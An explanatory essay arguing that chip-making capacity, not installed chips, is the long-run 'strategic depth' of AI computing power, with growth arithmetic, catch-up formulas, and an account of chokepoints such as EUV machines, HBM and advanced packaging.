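# Chip-making capacity and long-run competition in AI computing power

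## What does it mean to call chip factories the strategic depth behind computing power?

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialised processors, which companies buy by the tens of thousands and house in data centres. The processing power of this hardware is known as "compute". Developers need it to train a model and then to run the model for users, which usually takes more compute in total. According to data compiled in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. Governments now subsidise compute at home and restrict its sale to rivals.

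Only a few factories can make the most advanced of these processors, and one company in Taiwan makes most of them. Some people therefore argue that controlling the factories gives a country a greater long-run advantage than owning many chips today, because whoever controls the factories decides who gets future chips, and those will soon matter more. This role is why they call the factories "strategic depth", a military term for what lies behind an army's front line.

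An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend. Installed compute is the total processing power of the AI chips already running in data centres.

### One chip from design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, began shipping its Vera Rubin computers in volume in the second half of 2026. The Rubin GPU in them is a good example because its production involves nearly every firm important to this subject.

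An Nvidia chip starts as a design. Engineers specify what the chip should do, turn that into a circuit, and lay the circuit out as billions of connected transistors. American firms dominate the market for the software they use to do this. Chip designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, many of them from Arm, a Japanese-owned company based in Britain. The finished design is a set of files, and Nvidia has no factory of its own to make the chip.

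A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Some companies, such as Intel, run fabs to make their own designs. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and the leading foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. TrendForce, a market-research firm, relayed reports that TSMC began volume production of the Vera Rubin chips earlier in 2026 on its 3 nm process. That process is part of the leading edge, the most advanced manufacturing in volume production. Labels such as 3 nm and 2 nm once gave the size of a feature on the chip. They no longer measure any physical part, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

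*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes how a fab builds a chip one layer at a time. A deposition tool lays a film of material on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive substance called photoresist. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves parts of the photoresist to form the circuit pattern. Etching tools carve this pattern into the film beneath. The fab then cleans and flattens the surface and starts on the next layer. A chip may have dozens of layers and often takes more than 1,000 steps to make. American and Japanese companies, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, make most of the deposition and etching tools.

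The finest patterns call for EUV, or extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. The older method is immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet), which exposes the wafer through a film of water; it is the best that Chinese fabs may buy. A fab that has only DUV machines can still print finer features than one exposure allows by printing a single layer in several exposures. Engineers call this multipatterning, and it costs time and yield. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it enters directly into what a fab can deliver:

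working chips per month = wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield

Two fabs with the same number of wafers can therefore supply very different amounts of compute.

A finished GPU die (the bare piece of silicon cut from the wafer) is of little use without memory close by, because the processor would spend its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing them beside the processor. South Korean firms lead this market. SK hynix has been the main supplier, and Samsung announced with its first-quarter 2026 results that it had begun selling the newest generation, HBM4, for Vera Rubin. Each Rubin GPU uses eight stacks.

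Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies in one unit. TSMC does this too, under the name CoWoS, and the packaging firms Amkor of the United States and SPIL of Taiwan are adding capacity for Nvidia. The package also needs a substrate, the small board that carries it. In November 2026, Nvidia announced new substrate supply agreements with Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea.

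Manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the packaged chips into racks. One Vera Rubin rack is about the size of a large refrigerator and holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia is shipping more than 1,000 racks a month to cloud companies, according to Park Ji-eun's *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (iNews24, 2026). That makes at least 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 HBM stacks a month. The chips add to the world's installed compute once a cloud company has the racks running.

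Nvidia (2026) counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries working on Vera Rubin, with 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone. Most of those suppliers have competitors that could take over their orders. A chokepoint, by contrast, is a step with so few suppliers, which would take so long to replace, that whoever controls it can stop everything downstream.

### Strategic depth and the analogy

In military usage, strategic depth is the space and resources behind the front that let a state absorb losses and recover. Planners ask how far an attacker would have to advance to reach the capital, the big cities and the arms industry, and whether the defender could keep retreating until the attacker is too weak to continue.

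The Soviet Union in 1941 is the classic example of strategic depth. Between June and December its army fell back from occupied Poland to the outskirts of Moscow, while the government moved much of the country's industry east of the Ural Mountains. The distance gave the Soviet Union time, which its factories used to equip a larger army. The territory Germany captured had held 71 percent of Soviet iron ore, 63 percent of the coal and 58 percent of the capacity to make crude steel, according to "Wealth and Power," a chapter of Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Yet in 1942 Soviet factories built 24,446 tanks and German factories 9,200. At the invasion the Soviets had 211 divisions and the Germans 199. By January 1945 the Soviets had 473 and the Germans 276.

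In AI, the installed chips that currently train models and serve users are like forces in the field. Fabs are like the industry in the rear, and strategic depth is their capacity to replace and expand installed compute.

Replacement matters even if nobody ever attacks a data centre, because AI chips age fast. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, contrasts them with the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the boom of the late 1990s. Much of that cable later carried internet traffic, whereas AI processors lose their value quickly as more efficient generations arrive. Obsolescence therefore wears down a stock of chips, somewhat as combat losses wear down an army.

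The geography fits less well. A state's strategic depth normally lies behind its front, on its own soil. American companies own a large part of the world's installed compute, but the fabs that replenish it stand mostly in Taiwan, an island that China claims and threatens to take by force. The rear area is thus more exposed than the forces it supplies. (Some hold that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips itself deters an attack, a claim known as the silicon shield.)

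### Where the idea comes from

The analogy rests on an old distinction from the realist school of international relations, which explains world politics by states' competition for power. Mearsheimer, a leading realist, distinguishes military power from latent power. Military power is a state's armed forces, measured against those of its rivals, and latent power is the wealth and population from which it can build such forces. He argues that states watch both because a rich country with a small army can later become a major military power.

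His way of measuring latent power is somewhat relevant to chips. For 1816 to 1960, he combines a country's iron and steel production with its energy consumption, weighted equally. He wants to measure the wealth a state can actually mobilise and its level of technology, and for most of that period gross national product would have overstated the latent power of big peasant economies such as Russia's. After 1960 he switches to national product, partly because steel was becoming less important in the major economies. The right indicator therefore changes with the industry that war depends on. To call fabs strategic depth is in effect to propose advanced chip output as such an indicator for AI.

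Chip-making capacity is much narrower than national wealth, but Mearsheimer's account of the Second World War gives some reason to measure it separately. He estimates that the German economy in 1942 was over three times as strong as the Soviet one, yet the Soviets made more weapons. He concludes that latent power and military power need separate measures, because states convert different shares of their wealth into military power, do so with different efficiency, and buy different kinds of forces. Britain held close to 70 percent of the wealth of Europe's great powers between 1840 and 1860 and never raised an army to match. Taiwan is in a somewhat similar position today. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but sells most of them to foreign companies, so having the factories does not mean having the compute.

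The second source is research on compute governance, the use of computing hardware to steer AI. In a report written at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Khan and colleagues rated each country's strength in each segment of the chip supply chain. They called a segment a chokepoint if China had little or no capability in it and only the United States and its allies made the item. The chokepoints included leading-edge fab capacity, EUV machines and immersion DUV machines. In a companion brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan proposed export controls on chokepoints, with slowing the build-up of chip fabs as the first goal.

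Sastry and colleagues asked more broadly why anyone who wants to govern AI should start with hardware. They point to four properties: large computing clusters are easy to detect, a chip's owner can exclude others from using it, processing power is simple to count, and a handful of firms control several key steps of production. Most of these are less true of data and algorithms. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, for example, but two users cannot use the same processing power at once. They also describe the supply chain as inelastic, meaning that output is hard to raise quickly even when buyers will pay more.

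Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, connects the chip chokepoints to economists' existing theory of foreclosure, in which a firm that controls a bottleneck input denies it to rivals further down the chain. He argues that whoever controls an input no one else can supply in effect controls the output that requires it. He adds that an upstream input is usually a small part of the final product's cost, so a higher price for it changes little, and the main threat is losing the supply altogether.

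### The argument in four premises

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with four premises.

1. **New chips soon outweigh installed ones.** Production is so large relative to the existing stock, and improves so fast, that today's installed compute becomes a minor part of the total within a few years. If this were false, whoever owned the most chips now could live off that lead for a long time.

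2. **Nobody can copy the production quickly.** A state that loses access to leading-edge fabs cannot build equivalents before the gap in compute has grown large. Supporting parts of the chain take time as well: Kinsus expects its extra substrate lines for Nvidia to start up in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the added capacity in place in the third quarter of 2028. If rivals could catch up quickly, control of the present fabs would bring only a short advantage.

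3. **Chip production is what limits growth.** More chips mean more usable compute, and no other shortage binds first. Electricity is the obvious rival limit, and money is another. Were either the tighter constraint, a country with plentiful fabs would pile up processors that it could not power or pay for.

4. **Someone can hold production or deny it to others.** A government can keep fabs on its territory running and choose who receives the output, or it can cut a rival off from chips and from the tools to make them. Without this premise the first three would describe an important industry that gave nobody in particular any power.

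The conclusion is that whoever controls chip production decides who can keep expanding computing power. It depends on all four premises, because if any one fails, a rival can expand without access to those fabs. The premises are also matters of degree, so "soon" and "quickly" have to be compared. A rival that needs ten years to build its own fabs is at a serious disadvantage if new production far exceeds the installed stock within two years, but much less so if that takes fifteen.

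"Control" is the least precise word in the argument because it can refer to several different powers. TSMC's managers run its fabs. Taiwan's government has legal authority over those on the island, and the United States and the Netherlands can withhold the machines and parts that keep a fab running. An invading army could occupy the buildings. Some of these powers are enough to stop production but not to continue it.

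The four premises concern only who can get more computing power, so the conclusion is also not a forecast of who will lead in AI. Mearsheimer defines power as material assets, separate from the results a state gets with them, because the weaker side sometimes wins. Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with 449,000 front-line troops against Russia's 211,000 and lost nearly all of his. Similarly, an AI developer with less compute than a rival might use it better, since AI also requires algorithms, data and skilled people.

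## How fast does new production outweigh the chips already installed?

Testing the first premise, that new chips soon outweigh installed ones, takes some bookkeeping, of a kind that works for any fleet of machines:

change in installed compute = production − retirements

Production here is measured in processing power, so it rises when fabs make more chips or when each chip gets faster. Retirements are chips that break or that owners switch off.

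Suppose for now that owners retire nothing. If the stock grows by a factor G over a year, each unit of compute at the start has become G units, and G − 1 of them are new. The share of the stock that is less than a year old is therefore

(G − 1)/G = 1 − 1/G

If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60 percent of it is new at the end of that year. If it grows 4.6-fold, 78 percent is new. If it grows by a fifth, which would be fast in most industries, only 17 percent is new. Retirements raise all these shares because fabs must then make more new chips to reach the same total.

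If growth continues at the same pace, the chips running today shrink to 1/Gⁿ of the total after n years:

| Yearly growth of the stock | Today's chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 83% | 69% | 58% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 4.6-fold | 22% | 5% | 1% |

So the premise depends heavily on the growth rate.

### How fast the stock is growing

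Most of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of estimated shipments from the largest chip designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its unit is the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, as Google's TPUv7 can, counts as 2.3 of them. (AI developers now do much of their models' arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format.)

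Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so they have to be inferred. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's by splitting the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI hardware among chip models and dividing by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. The corresponding estimates were 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Most confidence intervals in Epoch AI's database span a factor of about two, so the second digit of these estimates is not reliable.

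By this count, the companies sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, out of about 20 million sold since 2022, so roughly half of the stock was less than a year old at the start of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. This is the growth of production, whereas G is the growth of the stock, but the stock comes to grow at the same rate when production grows steadily for several years. The measured rates are close. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which makes 62 percent of it less than a year old. Some companies have newer fleets than that. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so about three quarters of it would have been under a year old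 at the end of each year.

The size of the current stock is less certain. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites a July 2026 count of more than 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of roughly 44 million. A stock of 20 million growing 2.6-fold a year would have reached only about 35 million by the end of July. The difference is within the error of the estimates, and the sites still under construction may explain part of it.

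Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin chips by the end of July. Output also grows unevenly. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled the compute it shipped in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It shipped only about 65 percent more chips, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones.

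New production would quickly outweigh the installed chips even if production stopped growing tomorrow. A stock of computing power that has been growing steadily by 2.5-fold a year has a continuous growth rate of ln 2.5, or about 0.92, so fabs are currently adding 0.92 times the whole stock per year. If they held that pace, they would produce as much compute as the world now has in about 13 months, and today's chips would then make up half of the stock. The stock would keep growing after that, but more and more slowly in percentage terms.

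### Why capacity to run agents grew faster

Li's headline figure of 4.6-fold is for the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. By that measure, 78 percent of the world's capacity is less than a year old.

The two figures describe the same chips. They differ because H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, while Li's index of inference performance (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it) also takes into account memory and the links between chips. A model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with a record of the task so far, which gets very long for an agent. Faster memory and links therefore help agents more than faster arithmetic does. Memory has also improved faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI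 estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can read data, grows between 4.0-fold and 4.5-fold a year.

In benchmark results reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, each GPU in Nvidia's newer GB300 system served 57.5 agents at once, while each H200 served 1.4. The GB300 is rated for only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia publicises such results because they make its new product look good, and the gap would probably be narrower with a smaller model.

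For a company that mostly serves agents, an older chip is worth much less than its rating in H100-equivalents. Training depends more on arithmetic, so 60 percent is the safer figure for training.

### How long a head start lasts

These shares describe the whole world. For a contest between two sides, the important question is how long a large stock of installed chips protects its owner if the other side has the fabs.

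Take the extreme case, in which the leader has lost all access to new chips and its stock is frozen. The follower is D units of compute behind and now makes P units a year. If its output stays flat, it closes the gap in D/P years. If its output grows at a continuous rate g, then after T years it has added

P(e^(gT) − 1)/g

The follower draws level when this equals D. Solving for T gives the catch-up time:

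T = ln(1 + gD/P)/g

As before, g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 2.5-fold growth means g = 0.92.

If the leader has 10 units and adds none, a follower that has 2 units and makes 2 a year closes the gap of 8 in 4 years. If the follower's output instead grows 2.5-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of about 0.92, closing the gap takes ln(1 + 0.92 × 8/2)/0.92, or about 1.7 years.

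Because of the logarithm, a bigger head start delays the follower only a little when output is growing fast. If the leader starts with 18 units instead of 10, the gap doubles to 16. The follower then needs 8 years instead of 4 to close it if output is flat, but 2.3 years instead of 1.7 if output grows 2.5-fold a year. At that growth rate, doubling the gap never adds more than about nine months, the time output takes to double.

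Actual stocks are at least as lopsided as those in the example. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Call the world's stock 100, so that the gap is 62 and the fabs are making about 92 a year. If, purely for illustration, all of that output went to China and none to the United States, China would draw level in eight months without any growth in production. If it got only 9 units a year, in proportion to its present stock, it would need nearly seven years with flat output and a little over two with 2.5-fold growth. (Its own fabs may well supply less than that, since its stock includes imported chips.)

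These catch-up times depend mostly on the assumption that the leader adds no new chips. If the leader instead keeps adding Q units a year, and both sides' output grows at the same rate, P − Q replaces P in the formula, and the gap never closes if Q is as large as P. Having its own fabs is therefore not enough for a side to overtake a leader that still has a supply of chips. The short catch-up times apply only when the side with fabs has also cut off its rival's supply.

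### How long chips last and stay worth running

So far no chip has worn out. Now let both sides lose a fixed fraction δ of their chips each year. The leader's stock shrinks, while the follower has to make good its own losses as well as close the gap. When the algebra is done, δ simply joins g:

T = ln(1 + (g + δ)D/P)/(g + δ)

Wear thus shortens the catch-up time exactly as faster growth in the follower's output would. For the example with stocks of 10 and 2 and output of 2 a year, the results are:

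| Chips lost each year | Catch-up with flat output | Catch-up with output growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 9% | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| One in six (average life of six years) | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| One in three (average life of three years) | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |

Chip lifetimes matter a good deal if production is flat, but if it keeps growing as it has, even the difference between chips that last three years and chips that last forever shifts the timing by only about three months.

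The 9 percent figure comes from one of the few large public records of failures. Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory interrupted it another 72 times. Those 220 failures amount to a yearly rate of about 9 percent of the GPUs. Technicians can repair or restart some faulty GPUs, so the rate of permanent loss is probably lower, at least for an owner who can still get spare parts.

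Companies' accounts imply shorter lives for servers. A depreciation schedule spreads the cost of a server over the years its owner expects to use it. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the schedule for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI, and in the same month Meta lengthened its own to five and a half years. These schedules are weak evidence about the hardware, because two large buyers of similar equipment changed them in opposite directions and because longer schedules raise reported profit. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years.

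Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips from its totals, on the grounds that the stock is too young for retirements to make much difference. Its quarterly data support this, listing sales of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total for 2022 and 2023. If owners had scrapped all of those chips by the end of 2025, the stock of 20 million would have been 8 percent smaller.

A working chip can also stop being worth the electricity it uses. NVIDIA reports that on one agentic coding workload a GB300 system delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 system, and that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times as much again. If those figures are even roughly right, a company with a full data centre and no spare power can multiply its output by replacing chips that are only two or three years old. A company with spare power can run both old and new chips. Long contracts also slow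 turnover. OpenAI rents most of its compute on long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Some old chips may even have become more valuable. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. His reasons were that compute was scarce and that the same chip could now run much better models, whose output customers would pay more for. The scarcity may well continue. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that on current trends a shortage is likely soon, especially for agents that keep long records in memory, and that it will raise the price of the most capable models.

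None of this contradicts the bookkeeping, because an H100 can rise in price while it shrinks as a share of the total, but it does affect which loss rate to use for the frozen leader. Scrapping a working chip makes sense only for an owner who can buy a better one. A country cut off from new chips would keep its old ones running until they broke, and would try harder to do so as the shortage got worse. For such a country, the failure rate is a better guide than the depreciation schedule. Using the failure rate in the example gives a catch-up time of about 3.4 years with flat output or 1.6 years with growing output.

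### What if the contest is short?

The argument that fabs matter more than installed chips is weaker over short periods. At a growth rate that reduces today's chips to 6 percent of the total in three years, they still make up 40 percent after one year.

Installed chips also count for more than those percentages suggest, because their owners use them throughout each period, not just at its end. At 2.5-fold annual growth, and with every chip equally busy, the chips running now will do 61 percent of all computing over the next year, 35 percent over the next two years and 19 percent over the next three. New production therefore takes longer to dominate if the contest is decided by the total research and training a developer completes.

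Chips already on order also matter, because a chip spends months in manufacture and may wait again after delivery before a data centre uses it. If this pipeline holds six months' worth of growth, chips now installed or on their way would make up 63 percent of the stock in a year and 25 percent in two years. Gaining or losing a fab would change little in the first half-year. But orders still depend on the fab that has to fill them, so a buyer can count on delivered chips much more than on those still in production.

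Whether installed chips or new production matters more depends on when the contest is decided, and current forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) fall close to the point where new production overtakes the installed stock. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65 percent chance that "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, will arrive before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If such a system arrived at the end of 2027 and decided the contest immediately, the chips running in December 2026 would make up 37 percent of the stock at that point, or 59 percent with the pipeline included. The follower in the example, starting now with output growing 2.5-fold a year, would still need about seven more months to catch up.

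Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Three years from now, the chips running today would be about 6 percent of the total, and the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a year earlier. So a difference of a year or two between forecasts is enough to change whether installed chips or fabs matter more. Legg's estimate also leaves a 35 percent chance that minimal AGI comes in 2028 or later, when the fabs would count for more.

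The arrival of AGI would not necessarily end the contest, though. It might if the first developer used the system for AI research and gained a large lead before its rival's new chips were running. But AGI systems also need chips, and a side with more compute can run more copies. If the follower obtained a comparable system a year later, its larger output of chips could still put it ahead. Installed chips matter more than fabs only if the early lead produces an advantage that a rival with more compute cannot later undo.

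## Which steps of chip production are hardest to replace?

The argument's second premise, that nobody can copy the production quickly, is truer of some steps than of others. A fab needs machines, software, experienced staff and hundreds of materials. Losing any of them can stop it, but it can replace some within weeks and others not for a decade or more. Four questions separate real chokepoints from steps that merely have a dominant supplier:

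1. How many firms make the item, and in how many countries?
2. Could a fab use something else, or use less?
3. How long would a new supplier take to match the quality and volume?
4. Can buyers store enough to last until then?

The answers on time and storage belong together. If a fab has enough stock for S months of normal use and loses a fraction q of its supply, the stock lasts

S/q months

A three-month stock lasts three months if all supply stops, but ten months if only 30 percent of it stops. Output falls only if replacing the lost supply takes longer than the stock lasts.

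The harm from losing a supply also depends heavily on whether the fab uses the item up. A fab that can't get more gas must stop production once its tanks are empty, but one that can't get new machines can keep making chips with its old ones. It loses only the ability to expand, though that is still a serious loss when the world's stock of compute more than doubles each year.

### How an EUV machine works

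An EUV machine makes its 13.5 nm light from molten tin because no lamp emits enough light at that wavelength. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of the tin a second through a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits each one several times in flight. The early pulses flatten the droplet, and the last and strongest turns it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles so hot that it emits EUV light.

Air and glass both absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon but still absorbs roughly 30 percent of the light. After ten reflections, only about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) is left. If each mirror reflected 65 percent of the light instead of 70 percent, less than half as much would be left.

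The light bounces off the patterned plate, or mask, and carries the pattern to the wafer at a quarter of its original size. The machine prints an area of 26 by 33 mm at a time. The mask and wafer sit on separate stages that move in opposite directions during the exposure. Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, yet each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nm.

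ASML assembles these machines from a light source built in San Diego by its subsidiary Cymer, a mask stage built in Connecticut, and a wafer stage and optics made in Europe. The German company Carl Zeiss is the only maker of the main optics. Zeiss says that if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high. By Patel's count each machine needs about 18 of these mirrors, so the 70 or so machines ASML can now make in a year need fewer than 1,300. That is too few for mass production, and a small error in a mirror's shape or layers makes it useless.

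Patel expects ASML to make 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expand aggressively. A machine sells for $300 million to $400 million, and the AI industry could easily pay for more. But ASML depends on thousands of suppliers (more than ten thousand including indirect ones, Patel says), and the makers of scarce parts would all have to expand together. Many of these firms lived through earlier gluts and do not believe the forecasts for AI. Large guaranteed orders might overcome their caution, but it would still take time to train specialists and build precision equipment. In September 2026, toolmakers were waiting up to 40 months for critical parts (Wang, 2026, *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months*), so a part ordered then could arrive as late as January 2030.

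A new entrant would need even longer. ASML shipped its first prototype EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with EUV only in 2019. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up on the technology. Those trying now, including China, know that EUV works, but they would still have to find an optics supplier as capable as Zeiss or learn to make the optics themselves. The main substitute is multipatterning with immersion DUV machines, and ASML dominates that market too. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts Nikon's share of it at 9 percent, based on data from about 2021.

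### Service, spare parts and the other tools

An EUV machine is too big to ship whole. ASML assembles and tests it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the fab and reassembles them, which takes many months. Once it is running, tin from the light source gradually dirties the large mirror that gathers the light, and the droplet generators wear out. Technicians have to clean or replace these parts, while ASML's software keeps correcting the alignment of the stages and mirrors. ASML stations engineers at its customers' fabs for this work. Patel estimates that even with their help, the machines run only about 90 percent of the time. Service and upgrades made up €6.5 billion of ASML's €28.3 billion in sales in 2024.

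A toolmaker, or the government that regulates it, can hurt a fab by cutting off support for machines the fab already owns. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and American toolmakers soon pulled their staff out of YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. YMTC kept producing and later expanded, partly with Chinese tools. But it had no EUV machines, and older tools are easier to maintain without their maker. No fab with EUV machines is known to have lost ASML's support, so estimates of how long the machines would run without it are guesses. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also remotely disable its EUV machines at TSMC.

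Several other tools have almost as few makers. In Lin's figures, Applied Materials and Lam Research make all the tools that coat wafers with metal electrochemically. The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Screen make 96 percent of the machines that apply photoresist, and two other Japanese companies make 91 percent of the electron-beam tools that draw patterns without a mask. But a large market share does not always create a chokepoint. Japan supplies 88 percent of wafer handlers, but these are fairly simple, and five other countries make them. The Chinese company AMEC already makes etching tools, which TSMC has used in its 7 nm and 5 nm processes, though not for the finest features.

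### Why TSMC gets more from the same machines

Samsung and Intel also buy EUV machines from ASML, yet both have struggled for years to match TSMC. Samsung started producing 3 nm chips in June 2022, about six months before TSMC, but Korean newspapers reported poor yields, and most large customers chose TSMC.

Small differences in quality add up over a process this long. If a chip takes 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of the chips will work. If each succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, 90 percent will.

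Big chips suffer most. Engineers often estimate yield with the formula

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. The formula assumes that defects fall at random. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 cm² has a yield of 90 percent. A chip that fills the whole area an EUV machine can print at once, about 8.6 cm², has a yield of 42 percent. If the defect rate doubles, the phone chip's yield drops only to 82 percent, but the large chip's drops to 18 percent. The biggest AI processors come close to that size. Their designers soften the problem by including spare circuits: Nvidia's H100 has 144 processing blocks on the die, of which 132 at most have to work. Even so, a foundry that makes acceptable phone chips may be a poor supplier of AI chips.

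To lower the defect rate, a fab's engineers trace faults back through the production steps and adjust thousands of tool settings. They record some of what they learn in recipes, but some of it remains in the staff's experience. A fab that runs more wafers finds more faults to learn from, which favours the current leaders. Manufacturing Dive reported that TSMC told investors in April 2026 it would use its "manufacturing excellence" to get more wafers out of its fabs and make better use of capacity across its processes. Companies tend to praise themselves on such calls, but the plan suggests that know-how can partly substitute for new machines.

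Experienced engineers can take this knowledge to a new site. TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021. By the end of 2024 the fab was making 4 nm chips in volume, with yields TSMC described as comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC used its own recipes and brought hundreds of engineers from Taiwan. Intel has struggled despite decades of experience and access to the same tools, and its difficulties are a better guide to how long a rival without TSMC's people would need to catch up.

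### Memory, packaging and design software

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all HBM, and even they find a new generation hard to produce. Samsung announced a 12-layer version of HBM3E, the generation before the current one, in February 2024, but Korean media reported that it passed Nvidia's tests only in September 2025. Samsung, one of the largest memory makers in the world, thus needed about a year and a half to match a product that a competitor already sold. A newcomer would also have to build a fab, which takes two to three years by Patel's estimate. Finished memory can be stored, however, and Chinese companies bought large stocks before the United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024.

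TSMC performs about 90 percent of the advanced packaging for AI chips. Packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip supply a few years ago, but it has since eased. Patel says this is because joining dies is much simpler than making them, so firms can add capacity sooner. Intel's packaging method, EMIB, is a possible alternative for customers. According to Morningstar's *TSMC earnings*, investors expect Intel to win customers with it, but Morningstar thinks they overrate the threat to TSMC. The insulating film in the substrate under the chip is a less visible weak point. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, supplies nearly all of it, and *Ajinomoto's chip film faces supply test as AI demand climbs* (Wang, 2026) describes it as a pressure point for advanced packaging.

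Design software is harder to judge. Lin puts the American share at 96 percent, and rivals would need years to match the best tools, which have to work with detailed data from each foundry. But Lin also notes that software and licensed designs are easier to transfer than machines, and that China and several other countries design their own chips despite the American lead. In May 2025 the United States told the main suppliers to stop selling design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July. Those few weeks were too short to show much about how replaceable the software is, because a chip design takes a year or more and engineers could often continue with the tools they already had.

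### What concentration figures miss

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ s²

A single supplier gives 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same figure. Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each layer of AI production, as of July 2026:

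| Layer | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production (by country) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV machines | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration clearly rises towards the start of the supply chain, but the list is misleading as a ranking of chokepoints because the index covers only the first of the four tests. Gallium scores almost as high as EUV machines, but its supply would be easier to expand, since there are no idle factories to make more EUV machines. Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina, the source of aluminium, and could recover gallium from it by adding equipment. An assessment that Akimitsu cites puts the potential supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing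 at five times current production.

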